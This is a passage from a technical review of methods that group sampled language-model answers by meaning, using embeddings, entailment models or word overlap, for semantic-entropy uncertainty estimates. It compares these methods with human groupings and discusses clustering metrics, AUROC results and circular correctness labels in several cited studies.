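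Two explanations, summaries or other long responses can agree on nearly everything and differ on the one fact the user asked about. A single wrong date in a paragraph barely changes the vector. Comparing the responses claim by claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do for longer texts, keeps each comparison short, but it requires a program to find the claims and match them up, which uses some of the computation that embeddings are meant to save.

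### Adjusting the vectors for negation

Experiments by Ralev and colleagues showed that retraining an encoder on small edits can reduce its performance on other tasks. Cao's adapter leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights each coordinate of its vectors. In an invented example, the vectors have three coordinates, which stand for topic, phrasing, and whether the sentence is negated.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the original | Cosine after tripling the third coordinate |
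|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | (4, −2, 1) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Negation | (4, 2, −1) | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Unrelated sentence, not negated | (−4, 2, 1) | −0.52 | −0.10 |

Before the change, the negation is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Afterwards, the paraphrase is closer, but the unrelated sentence has also moved towards the original because neither is negated and negation now has more weight. In this way, separating negation better could reduce agreement with human similarity ratings.

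This drawback was small in Cao's tests, described earlier. The original encoders scored 59% on the paraphrase test, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three candidates, and the adjusted encoders still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time.

Real encoders spread negation over many coordinates that also carry other information, so no set of weights can isolate it as cleanly as in the example. The weights Cao chose for negation and antonyms may not help with quantities, obligations or roles. A team using the adapter to group answers would have to choose a new threshold, because reweighting changes the cosines of all pairs.

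### Tests on larger encoders

Many of the encoders in these tests are small by current standards. Rizwan and colleagues included two larger ones, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, with about 8 and 12 billion parameters. They counted a success when the encoder placed a sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than to an edited sentence with similar wording.

Both encoders were nearly perfect when the edit changed an entity. On a second dataset, SugarCrepe++, they also did best when the main object of a description changed. They did much worse when the edit changed only an attribute, such as color or size, or changed a relation, such as who did something to whom. A larger encoder may thus be reliable for answers that name a person or place but unreliable for answers that describe how things are arranged.

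In the translation test by Michail and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily with size among the Qwen3-Embedding encoders, but the largest was still less accurate than LaBSE, an encoder from 2020 with less than a tenth as many parameters.

| Encoder | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.752 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.801 |
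| LaBSE | 0.879 |

Michail and colleagues instructed the Qwen encoders to represent every detail of the text and avoid matching hard negatives. The comparison still favors LaBSE, because its developers trained it with hard negatives to match translations. The averages also include many languages with little training data, so they don't show how the Qwen encoders would compare on English answers alone.

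LaBSE's results in English are a reason not to choose an encoder from this table. In the test by Li and colleagues, it had the highest score of the 29 encoders when the paraphrases kept most of the original words, but its score fell to 0.54 when they did not. An encoder for grouping answers has to detect small changes and ignore free rewording. Translations usually preserve the details of a sentence, so training on them may teach an encoder only the first of these.

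## Comparison with groupings made by people

Researchers group sets of responses that one model gave to one question, but tests on controlled pairs don't include such sets. A more direct test is to have a person sort one of these sets by meaning and compare the result with a program's groups. Very few studies have done this for embeddings.

### Scoring the match between two groupings

Pairwise agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of answer pairs that the person and the program both group together or both keep apart.

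The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) ignores the pairs that both keep apart. If the person puts P pairs together, the program puts Q pairs together, and T pairs are together in both groupings, the index is

T / √(PQ).

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Let p(a, b) be the share of answers that fall in the person's group a and the program's group b. The mutual information is

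Σ p(a, b) ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ),

and a common version of NMI divides it by the average of the two groupings' entropies. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that reveal nothing about each other score 0.

In the earlier Louvre example, seven of the ten answers are Paris, two are London and one is Lyon. A person who groups them correctly puts 22 of the 45 pairs together, 21 for Paris and one for London. A program that merges London with Lyon puts 24 pairs together, including those 22. The person and the program agree on 43 of the 45 pairs, or 0.96, and the FMI is 22/√(22 × 24), also 0.96. The table gives the scores for this mistake and several others.

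| What the program does | Group sizes | Pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges London with Lyon | 7, 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Merges Paris with London | 9, 1 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Splits Paris into two wordings | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Swaps the Lyon answer with a Paris answer | 7, 2, 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Puts all the answers in one group | 10 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
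| Gives every answer its own group | ten groups of 1 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

All three measures detect the swap, which leaves the entropy unchanged, but they rank the mistakes differently. Merging Paris with London scores higher than splitting Paris under FMI, while the split scores higher under NMI.

Each measure can also score a useless grouping well above 0. A program that puts every answer in one group gets an FMI of 0.70 here because most of the answers belong together. One that puts each answer in its own group gets an NMI of 0.52. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the mutual information expected from random assignment, so both programs score 0. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) uses the adjusted version to compare how people and a language model group the same utterances.

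### Embeddings against one person's groups

McCabe and colleagues compared embeddings and entailment models with human groupings of real responses. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions that ask for one answer but have several correct ones, such as "Name a continent on Earth". Removing duplicates and unsuitable questions left 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the responses by meaning.

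The embedding method used the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 and grouped its vectors with DBSCAN. The radius is a cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so a radius of 0.05 links answers with a cosine of at least 0.95. The method was also tested with HDBSCAN, a variant that needs no fixed radius. The bidirectional entailment method used either GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, or a small NLI model, which was not. The table gives average scores for questions on which the person found more than one meaning.

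| Method | FMI | NMI | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Embeddings nearly match entailment at a radius of 0.05. They score slightly higher on FMI, slightly lower on pairwise agreement, and between the two entailment models on NMI. McCabe and colleagues conclude that entailment agrees best with the human labels by most measures, but the differences are small and based on one person's labels.

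With a radius of 0.15, the method largely fails. NMI drops to 0.27, as would be expected if the method put nearly everything in one group, but FMI stays at 0.79 in that situation, so anyone looking only at FMI could miss the failure.

The useful range of radii is therefore narrow. Lowering the required cosine from 0.95 to 0.85 loses most of the information about the person's groups. A radius that suits one encoder may fail with another, since some encoders give even unrelated sentences cosines well above 0.6. HDBSCAN needs no radius, but it did worse on every measure than DBSCAN with the three smaller radii.

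A researcher with no human labels would not know to choose a radius of 0.05. McCabe and colleagues also scored every radius on the same questions, so picking the best one afterwards slightly overstates how well the method would do on new questions. A fairer test would choose the radius on some hand-sorted questions and score it on others. Gautam and colleagues instead tune their cosine threshold to detect wrong answers as well as possible. This requires examples already marked right or wrong, and the resulting threshold may not be the one that best matches human groups.

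The questions probably favor embeddings because many of the answers differ in a name, and large encoders separate changed names from paraphrases much better than they separate changed relations. Having 100 responses also helps DBSCAN, which may treat a meaning as noise if it appears only once or twice in a sample of ten. The test provides little evidence about explanations, instructions or answers that contradict each other because of a single "not".

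McCabe and colleagues also list scores for questions on which the person found only one meaning, but these columns are probably mislabeled or computed differently. If all the answers belong together, merging more of them should improve the match, yet the NMI in these columns falls from 0.65 to 0.25 as the radius grows from 0.05 to 0.15. The columns are therefore not evidence about such questions, and they are a reason to treat the rest of the table with some caution.

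### How often entailment gets the groups wrong

Agreement with entailment is evidence for a measure only if entailment itself groups answers well. Farquhar and colleagues compared the entailment judgments of several models with those of human raters. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with the raters and led to good error detection. For claims from biographies, they used the smaller model DeBERTa, which misses slightly more true entailments, and loosened the matching rule to compensate.

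A method can agree well with people on whether pairs of answers match, yet group all the answers correctly for only a few questions. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) sampled ten GPT-4o answers per question from specialist medical exams and grouped them by bidirectional entailment. Three specialists in obstetrics and gynecology then checked the groups for 105 randomly chosen questions. The grouping was fully correct for only 30% of these questions, although the entropy scores helped to identify wrong answers.

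That standard is strict because every group had to contain a single meaning and no two groups could share one. If a program judged each of the 45 pairs independently, it would need to be about 97.4% accurate on each pair to get all of them right on 30% of questions. Real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows that a result of 30% doesn't mean that most pairs were wrong.

Short answers are easier to group. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit that found groups made by an NLI model to be 94% accurate. Claude 4.5 first judged whether each group had one meaning and whether different groups had different meanings, and people then reviewed its verdicts. Reviewers who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with groups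 people made themselves.

Most of the errors in that audit were refusals that the NLI model had wrongly split into different groups. "I am not sure" and a long explanation of why the information is unavailable both mean that the model has no answer, but neither text strictly entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues had to handle refusals separately when they tested GPT-4. If more than half of the answers to a question contained "unknown", "unclear" or similar wording, they ignored the grouping result and set the uncertainty to its maximum.

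Strict entailment also splits answers that differ only in detail. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote a march for, where the sampled answers include "queen elizabeth" and "queen elizabeth ii". The longer answer entails the shorter one, but the shorter doesn't entail the longer, so bidirectional entailment puts them in different groups. George VI has a probability of 0.625, and the two Elizabeth answers and Edward VIII have 0.125 each. The entropy is 1.07, but merging the two Elizabeth answers would reduce it to 0.90.

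Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep the groups separate but record which one entails the other. Cosine similarity could not show this because it is symmetric. The researchers divide the probability of the vague answer equally between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. They also confirm that predicted entailment, like matching by a cosine threshold, is not perfectly transitive.

### Language models that judge the whole set

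A language model can also read all the responses at once and group them, instead of testing them in pairs. This avoids the chain problem and lets researchers specify in the prompt which differences matter. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, tells GPT-5-mini to separate answers with different diagnoses, different drugs or incompatible plans.

People inspected 50 of its groups and confirmed that the responses in each were similar. This check can detect responses that were wrongly grouped together but not similar responses that were wrongly separated, so a program that put every response in its own group would pass.

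*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compares a language model's judgments with human ones more directly. Two experts gave each of 100 lists of five responses a confidence score based on how the responses grouped by meaning, and settled their differences by discussion. The model's score matched the experts' exactly for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

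The paper calls the model a robust substitute for human grouping. That is reasonable for ranking lists from consistent to inconsistent, but a third of the model's scores differed from those based on human grouping. Even when the scores match, the groups used to calculate them may differ.

### Training on human judgments

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier trained on human judgments to count how many distinct responses a model gives to open-ended requests. It treats two responses as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are functionally equivalent, even though neither entails the other.

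They labeled 1,100 pairs of responses from a range of models, trained a DeBERTa classifier on 1,000 of them, and kept 100 for testing. To form groups, they compared each new response with a random member of each existing group and added it to the first group that matched.

On the test pairs, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.811. The main text gives an accuracy of 79%, but an appendix gives 71%. The F1 score supports the higher figure. F1 is 2T/(2T + E), where T is the number of equivalent pairs correctly identified and E is the number of errors. With 21 errors (79% accuracy) and 45 equivalent pairs identified, F1 is 90/111, or 0.811. With 29 errors (71% accuracy), no whole number T gives 0.811.

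The classifier is 79% accurate, so it gets about one pair in five wrong even though it was trained on this exact task. This may be partly because whether two responses count as equivalent depends heavily on the request. Changing a character's name leaves a story functionally the same. GPT-4o's responses to a request to roll a 20-sided die differ in little more than the number, but responses with different numbers are not equivalent. A single cosine threshold would have to group the stories together and separate the die rolls, although the edits are small in both cases.

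Zhang and colleagues also tried BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, and BERTScore, which matches the vectors of individual tokens. All three diverged from the human labels. This suggests that untrained similarity scores measure functional equivalence poorly, but the comparison did not include the cosine of sentence embeddings. The labels are also limited because, according to the paper, one author did the annotation, and the paper does not report whether a second person would have agreed.

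### Combining embeddings with entailment

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, group 70 million claims taken from the responses of 27 language models. Testing every pair for entailment would take too much computation, so they use embeddings to find the claims closest to each one and test only those. A claim joins a group if it and at least one member entail each other. DBSCAN then breaks up the larger groups.

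For 1,000 claims, testing all pairs in both directions takes about one million runs of the entailment model, while testing only the 20 nearest neighbors of each claim takes at most 40,000. The encoder then only has to place equivalent claims among the nearest neighbors. It does not matter if a negation is there too, because the entailment model can reject it.

To evaluate the groups, two people rated the quality of 100 examples on a scale from 1 to 5. For another 360 cases, they judged whether a claim left out of a group belonged in it. A third person broke ties. Wright and colleagues then developed prompts for a judge model. Its quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the human labels, and they applied it to 15,000 samples.

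The model used as a judge gave the combined method an average quality rating of 4.17 and marked about 14% of the nearby claims left out of a group as belonging in it. Its judgments only partly match those of people.

### How far people agree with each other

We cannot expect a program to match one person's groups better than another person would. Two annotators rated group quality for Wright and colleagues, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. They agreed more often, in 87% of cases, on the narrower question of whether a particular claim belonged in a group. Agreement was higher still, at 92%, when Bulian and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and a single pair of answers to compare.

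People agree much less when asked about similarity in general. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark that includes texts and images, people judged which of two pairs was more similar. For items with exactly two annotations, Cohen's kappa was 0.056, barely above chance. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to comparisons that allow more than one reasonable interpretation. An encoder that doesn't match people's choices on such comparisons is not necessarily wrong.

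Asking annotators about content and style separately may help. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of responses, first overall and then separately for content and style. Some of the pairs had been edited to vary the style while keeping the content. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether an encoder follows meaning or style, but the ratings don't determine where one group should end and the next begin.

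Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that people also often disagree about entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another, and that the disagreement persists with more raters and with different amounts of context. The uncertainty of entailment models did not reflect this disagreement, so a model can be confident about a pair on which people are divided.

For this reason, *Calibrated?* describes the grouping of open-ended responses as "inherently underdetermined". Several groupings may be valid, depending on how much detail matters. The paper argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair if the same level of detail applies to every question. If answers that give a year are grouped separately from answers that give an exact date for one question, but together with them for another, their entropies are hard to compare.

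One reasonable disagreement can lower the scores considerably. Suppose that one of the seven Paris answers is "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris". One person groups it with the other six, and another gives it its own group. Even if they agree about everything else, their pairwise agreement is only 0.87, and both FMI and NMI are 0.85. Several of the scores that McCabe and colleagues report for embeddings and entailment are close to these. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how much of the gap between a program's score and a perfect score comes from error, and how much from differences that two careful people would also have. A second person's groups for the same responses would show how high a program can be expected to score.

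## Whether embedding groups predict wrong answers

Most papers turn embedding groups into an uncertainty score and check whether the score is higher on questions the model gets wrong. They do not compare the groups with ones made by people.

### The usual test

The test depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

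1. Sample about ten answers to each question, typically at a temperature of 1, and compute an uncertainty score from them.
2. Sample one more answer at a low temperature, usually 0.1. It stands in for the answer a user would get.
3. Compare that answer with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong.
4. Compute the AUROC of the uncertainty score for detecting wrong answers.

None of these steps checks whether the answers are grouped correctly. In the Louvre example, swapping the Lyon answer with a Paris answer would leave the entropy, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

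### Replacing entailment with embeddings

Raveendran and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They kept the formula for semantic entropy but, instead of using entailment, grouped answers by applying K-medoids, as described earlier, to embeddings from SimCSE, a contrastively trained encoder. They tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each and are old by 2026 standards. They used five datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, search queries, arithmetic and biomedicine, and prompted the models to answer as briefly as possible.

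Their method had the best or tied-best AUROC of seven methods in 15 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. Predictive entropy, in the last column, does not group answers by meaning.

| Dataset | Embedding groups | Entailment groups | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.720 |
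| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.748 | 0.738 | 0.715 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.744 |

Embedding groups scored an average of 0.791 over all 20 combinations, and entailment groups averaged 0.786. In every combination, the two scores differed by less than the standard deviation that Raveendran and colleagues report. With Falcon on TriviaQA, for example, the scores were 0.796 ± 0.02 for embedding groups and 0.791 ± 0.02 for entailment groups.

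Embeddings beat entailment in 16 of the 20 combinations, and that consistency is some evidence that their small advantage is real. But tuning alone might account for the average gain of 0.005. In the search described earlier, Raveendran and colleagues tried 450 combinations of cut-offs for the embedding method on each model and dataset, and they do not describe a separate set of test questions. Entailment clustering has no comparable cut-offs to tune.

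Tuning also requires marked answers, which a team with a new model or subject may not have. Raveendran and colleagues do not state how they marked theirs.

On arithmetic problems, embeddings predicted wrong answers less well than entailment did for three of the four models. A possible reason is that an encoder may place numerical answers such as "7" and "8" close together. The difference is small, though, and the test does not show how the answers were grouped.

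The results suggest that, on short answers, embedding groups can predict errors about as well as entailment groups. Raveendran and colleagues also report the average accuracy on the remaining questions as a program rejects more of the most uncertain ones. Their method was best or tied for best on that measure in 13 of the 20 combinations.

### Average cosine without groups

In an earlier paper, *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) score each question without grouping the answers. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. It ranks questions in the same order as Gruber and Buettner's kernel entropy with a cosine kernel.

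They argue that entailment is too strict, citing three pairs of answers that their entailment model did not accept as equivalent. One pair, "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body", had a cosine of 0.974. The other two pairs had cosines of 0.893 and 0.927. These examples show that entailment can split answers most people would group. But without cosines for answers that disagree, they do not show that cosine can distinguish agreement from disagreement.

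Grewal and colleagues sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their score matched or beat semantic entropy on all three datasets they used. For one of them, NQ Open, they also chose the threshold for each method that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Right answers accepted: cosine | Right answers accepted: semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted: cosine | Wrong answers accepted: semantic entropy |
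|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 76% | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 56% | 33% | 23% |

They take semantic entropy's lower acceptance of right answers as evidence that it overestimates uncertainty. But the cosine score also accepted more wrong answers, so part of the difference comes from its more lenient threshold. The cosine score still separated right from wrong answers somewhat better. With Llama, its acceptance rate was 52 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 49 points for semantic entropy.

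### A larger gain from SINdex

*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage over entailment. It attaches the question to each of ten answers, embeds the result with the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and merges groups while the average cosine between them is at least 0.95. It then multiplies each group's share of the answers, p, by the average cosine inside the group to get an adjusted share, p′, and computes −Σ p′ log p′.

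The tests covered four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 400 questions from each of four datasets. SINdex had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.057 on average. For example, with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, SINdex scored 0.833 and semantic entropy scored 0.739.

The adjustment is meant to make looser groups count as more uncertain, but it can lower the entropy. Abdaljalil and colleagues state that it can only raise the entropy, but their argument wrongly assumes that the adjusted shares still sum to one. If all the answers fall into one group with an average cosine of 0.95, the entropy does rise, from 0 to 0.05. But if ten answers form five pairs, each with a cosine of 0.96, it falls from 1.61 to 1.58.

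The adjustment is small because the groups are already tight. Its main effect may be to rank questions whose ten answers all fall into one group, since ordinary semantic entropy scores them all zero. That could raise the AUROC without improving the groups.

Abdaljalil and colleagues illustrate their better grouping with six answers to the question "Which planet is third from the sun?" Their method sorts the answers into Earth, Saturn and Mars, and puts "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" with "The answer is Saturn". The entailment method makes five groups. The example is encouraging, but it is only one question, and they do not check the groups for the others. A more serious problem is that they used the same encoder to group the answers and to grade them.

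### A word-overlap score that beats semantic entropy

The method in Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, is called Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy. It scores n answers as

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where f is any similarity measure and τ controls how strongly an answer's closest neighbors dominate the sum. The score is low when each answer has others close to it, and a single odd answer has limited influence.

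Despite the method's name, the main experiments use ROUGE-L for f, so they measure only shared words. The table gives the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets. The last column shows an older baseline that averages the word overlap between answers.

| Model | Nearest neighbor, ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
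| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A score based on shared words beat semantic entropy with all six models. Even the older baseline came within 0.02 of semantic entropy with every model except Phi-3-mini.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried measuring similarity with an entailment model and with the cosine between embeddings from a Qwen2-7B-based encoder that ranked first on the MTEB benchmark. They compared the three measures only on translation and summarization, using outputs from Phi-3-mini. The scores below measure how much rejecting the most uncertain outputs improves average quality, with 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for rejecting in the best possible order.

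| Task and measure of quality | Embeddings | Entailment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Translation, BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Summarization, ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summarization, BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

ROUGE-L was best or tied in every row, but in two rows it had an advantage because it also measured the quality of the outputs. BERTScore compares token vectors, so it too may favor shared wording. The comparison shows that a score can predict quality well without any model of meaning, but not that word overlap would beat embeddings on question answering.

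It is also unclear why the method improves on the older baseline. When τ is 100, the formula almost reduces to the average ROUGE-L between answers, so it should rank questions in nearly the same order as the baseline. Yet at that setting Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, while the baseline scored 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. Some other difference between the two programs may explain more of the improvement than the focus on nearest neighbors does.

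### Predicting errors without measuring meaning

Suppose a model is asked ten times which city each of several museums is in. It repeats one city, such as "Paris", for the museums it gets right and names ten different cities for those it gets wrong. Counting distinct strings would then predict the wrong answers with an AUROC of 1. An encoder that cannot tell a paraphrase from a reversal of meaning would do equally well, provided it gives different strings different vectors.

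When a model has learned little about a subject, its answers can vary in wording, length and meaning at once, so any measure of this spread can help predict errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the mean and standard deviation of answer length often predicted errors as well as or better than more elaborate methods, including semantic entropy, even though answer length does not measure whether answers mean the same thing.

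Grouping answers correctly does not guarantee a good prediction of which are wrong. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* gives the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten answers and Canberra in one. The groups are correct, but their entropy is low because the model mostly repeats the same wrong answer.

To catch such cases, the method raises the uncertainty when the groups look unstable. It scales the entropy to a value u between 0 and 1, then multiplies the odds, u/(1 − u), by a factor between 1 and 2. In the example, this raises u from 0.55 to 0.62, which is above the cut-off of 0.58, so the system declines to answer.

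But this calculation doesn't depend on which city is the capital. If nine answers said Canberra and one said Sydney, and the vectors were arranged in the same way, the system would decline to give the right answer. If all ten said Sydney, u and the odds would both be 0. Multiplying the odds would leave them at 0, and the system would return the wrong answer.

Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. If a model answers "Name a continent on Earth" with each of the seven continents equally often, it is always right, but its semantic entropy is ln 7, or about 1.95. An encoder that wrongly put all seven in one group would lower the entropy to zero, and this mistake would improve the AUROC.

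These cases may help explain why semantic entropy did poorly in *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven datasets combined. Semantic entropy with an entailment model had an AUROC of 0.595, and a set of five measures of disagreement between embeddings reached 0.575. The datasets included yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to vary, and unanswerable questions, to which the model consistently invented answers.

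Bera and colleagues also trained a classifier on 31 features, including both kinds of score, which reached an AUROC of 0.812. They conclude that no single signal is enough. However, the share of wrong answers ranged from 27% on one dataset to 85% on another. Based on the dataset sizes and error rates they list, a classifier given only the name of the dataset each question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.78.

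They scaled the features separately for each dataset, which removes some, but not necessarily all, clues to which dataset a question came from. When they trained and tested on one dataset at a time, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.75. Smaller training sets could explain part of the drop. Even so, the result supports the claim that semantic entropy performs poorly on such a mixture more than it supports the claim that combining 31 features solves the problem.

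### When the labels share the score's mistakes

The test is circular if the same measure both groups the answers and marks them right or wrong. For example, a model might answer 100 questions correctly, always using the words of the reference answer on 50 of them and varying its wording on the other 50.

An encoder that is too sensitive to wording would split the varied answers to those 50 questions into several groups, giving the questions high uncertainty scores. It might also give their low-temperature answers a low cosine similarity to the reference and mark them wrong. The AUROC would then be 1, even though the model made no errors.

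SINdex is the clearest example of this problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues mark an answer correct if its cosine similarity with the reference is above 0.95, and they use the same encoder and threshold to group answers. They compared four encoders and several thresholds for grouping, and the best were the encoder that had produced the labels and the threshold of 0.95. Both may be good choices, but mistakes shared by the grouping and the labels would also raise their scores.

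The comparison with semantic entropy is also uneven, because semantic entropy uses an entailment model, which makes different mistakes from the encoder that marked the answers. This could account for part of SINdex's average gain of 0.057. Raveendran and colleagues found a gain of only 0.005, although they used different models, datasets and a different encoder.

The same circularity affects *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*. It marks a response correct when the response's embedding is close enough to the reference answer's, and it computes both embeddings with the same encoder it uses to group responses. The paper does not give the threshold. It reports an AUROC of 0.88 for its method on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy.

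Changing the encoder made almost no difference with Llama-3-8B, where four encoders had AUROCs between 0.855 and 0.860. This is surprising because encoders differ widely on controlled tests of meaning. If the correctness labels changed with the encoder, the paper checked each encoder against that encoder's own judgments. If the labels stayed fixed, the result suggests that predicting errors depends little on the abilities those tests measure.

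The cut-off for grouping did affect the AUROC, which was 0.72 at a cosine distance of 0.10, peaked at 0.83 at 0.35, and fell to 0.65 at 0.70. The paper describes the method as grouping equivalent answers correctly at the peak, but its evidence is the AUROC, not an inspection of the groups.

A cosine distance of 0.35 is a cosine similarity of 0.65, far below the 0.95 that Abdaljalil and colleagues found best with the same family of small encoders. They attached the question to each answer, which raises the similarities, so the two values are not directly comparable. A cut-off chosen by AUROC depends on the rest of the procedure, so it cannot serve as a general definition of equivalence.

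Circular labels also weaken the method's statistical guarantee. A conformal method uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off so that a stated error rate holds for new ones. Here, the theorem guarantees that the system accepts at least, say, 90% of the questions it answers correctly, but it does not limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a system could accept 90 of each and satisfy the theorem, even though half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

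In the experiments, 8.8% of accepted answers were wrong at the 90% setting. But an answer is considered correct if its cosine with the reference is high enough. If the encoder gives "It is not in Paris" a high enough cosine with "It is in Paris", the contradiction counts as correct in both the theorem and the 8.8% figure.

Bera and colleagues also mark answers by cosine, with a cut-off of 0.85. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect substitute for checking facts and suggest that people check a subset of the labels.

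Marking answers by word overlap can distort the results too. Grewal and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is above 0.3. The wrong answer "The Louvre is in London" scores 0.8 against the reference "The Louvre is in Paris", so it would count as correct. The right answer "The museum stands in central Paris" scores 0.29 if the reference is just "Paris", so it would be marked wrong, as would any answer of six or more words against a one-word reference.

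Nguyen and colleagues label answers using token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, so "It is in Paris" is marked wrong when the reference answer is "Paris". Longer answers are therefore more likely to be marked wrong. They can also vary more in wording, which raises an uncertainty score based on ROUGE-L. Length can thus make high uncertainty scores coincide with "wrong" labels even when the answers are correct.

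This may explain part of the pattern in their results. The advantage over semantic entropy was 0.01 for Llama2-7B, whose answers averaged 2.3 words, and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, whose answers averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words. Nguyen and colleagues give a different explanation, which also fits these numbers. They argue that longer answers fall into more groups, and that semantic entropy ignores how similar answers are within and between groups.

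Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that a bias shared by the uncertainty score and the correctness labels systematically distorts the ranking of methods by AUROC, so adding more questions would not remove the distortion. They tested seven ways of marking answers, including word overlap and embeddings, with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets. Language models acting as judges were the least affected by answer length.

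How answers are labeled right or wrong can change results substantially. *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE with a model judge that agreed better with people. The measured performance of perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, then fell by up to 45.9%, and that of Eigenscore, which measures the spread of a model's internal vectors, fell by up to 30.4%.

### When a ranking is enough

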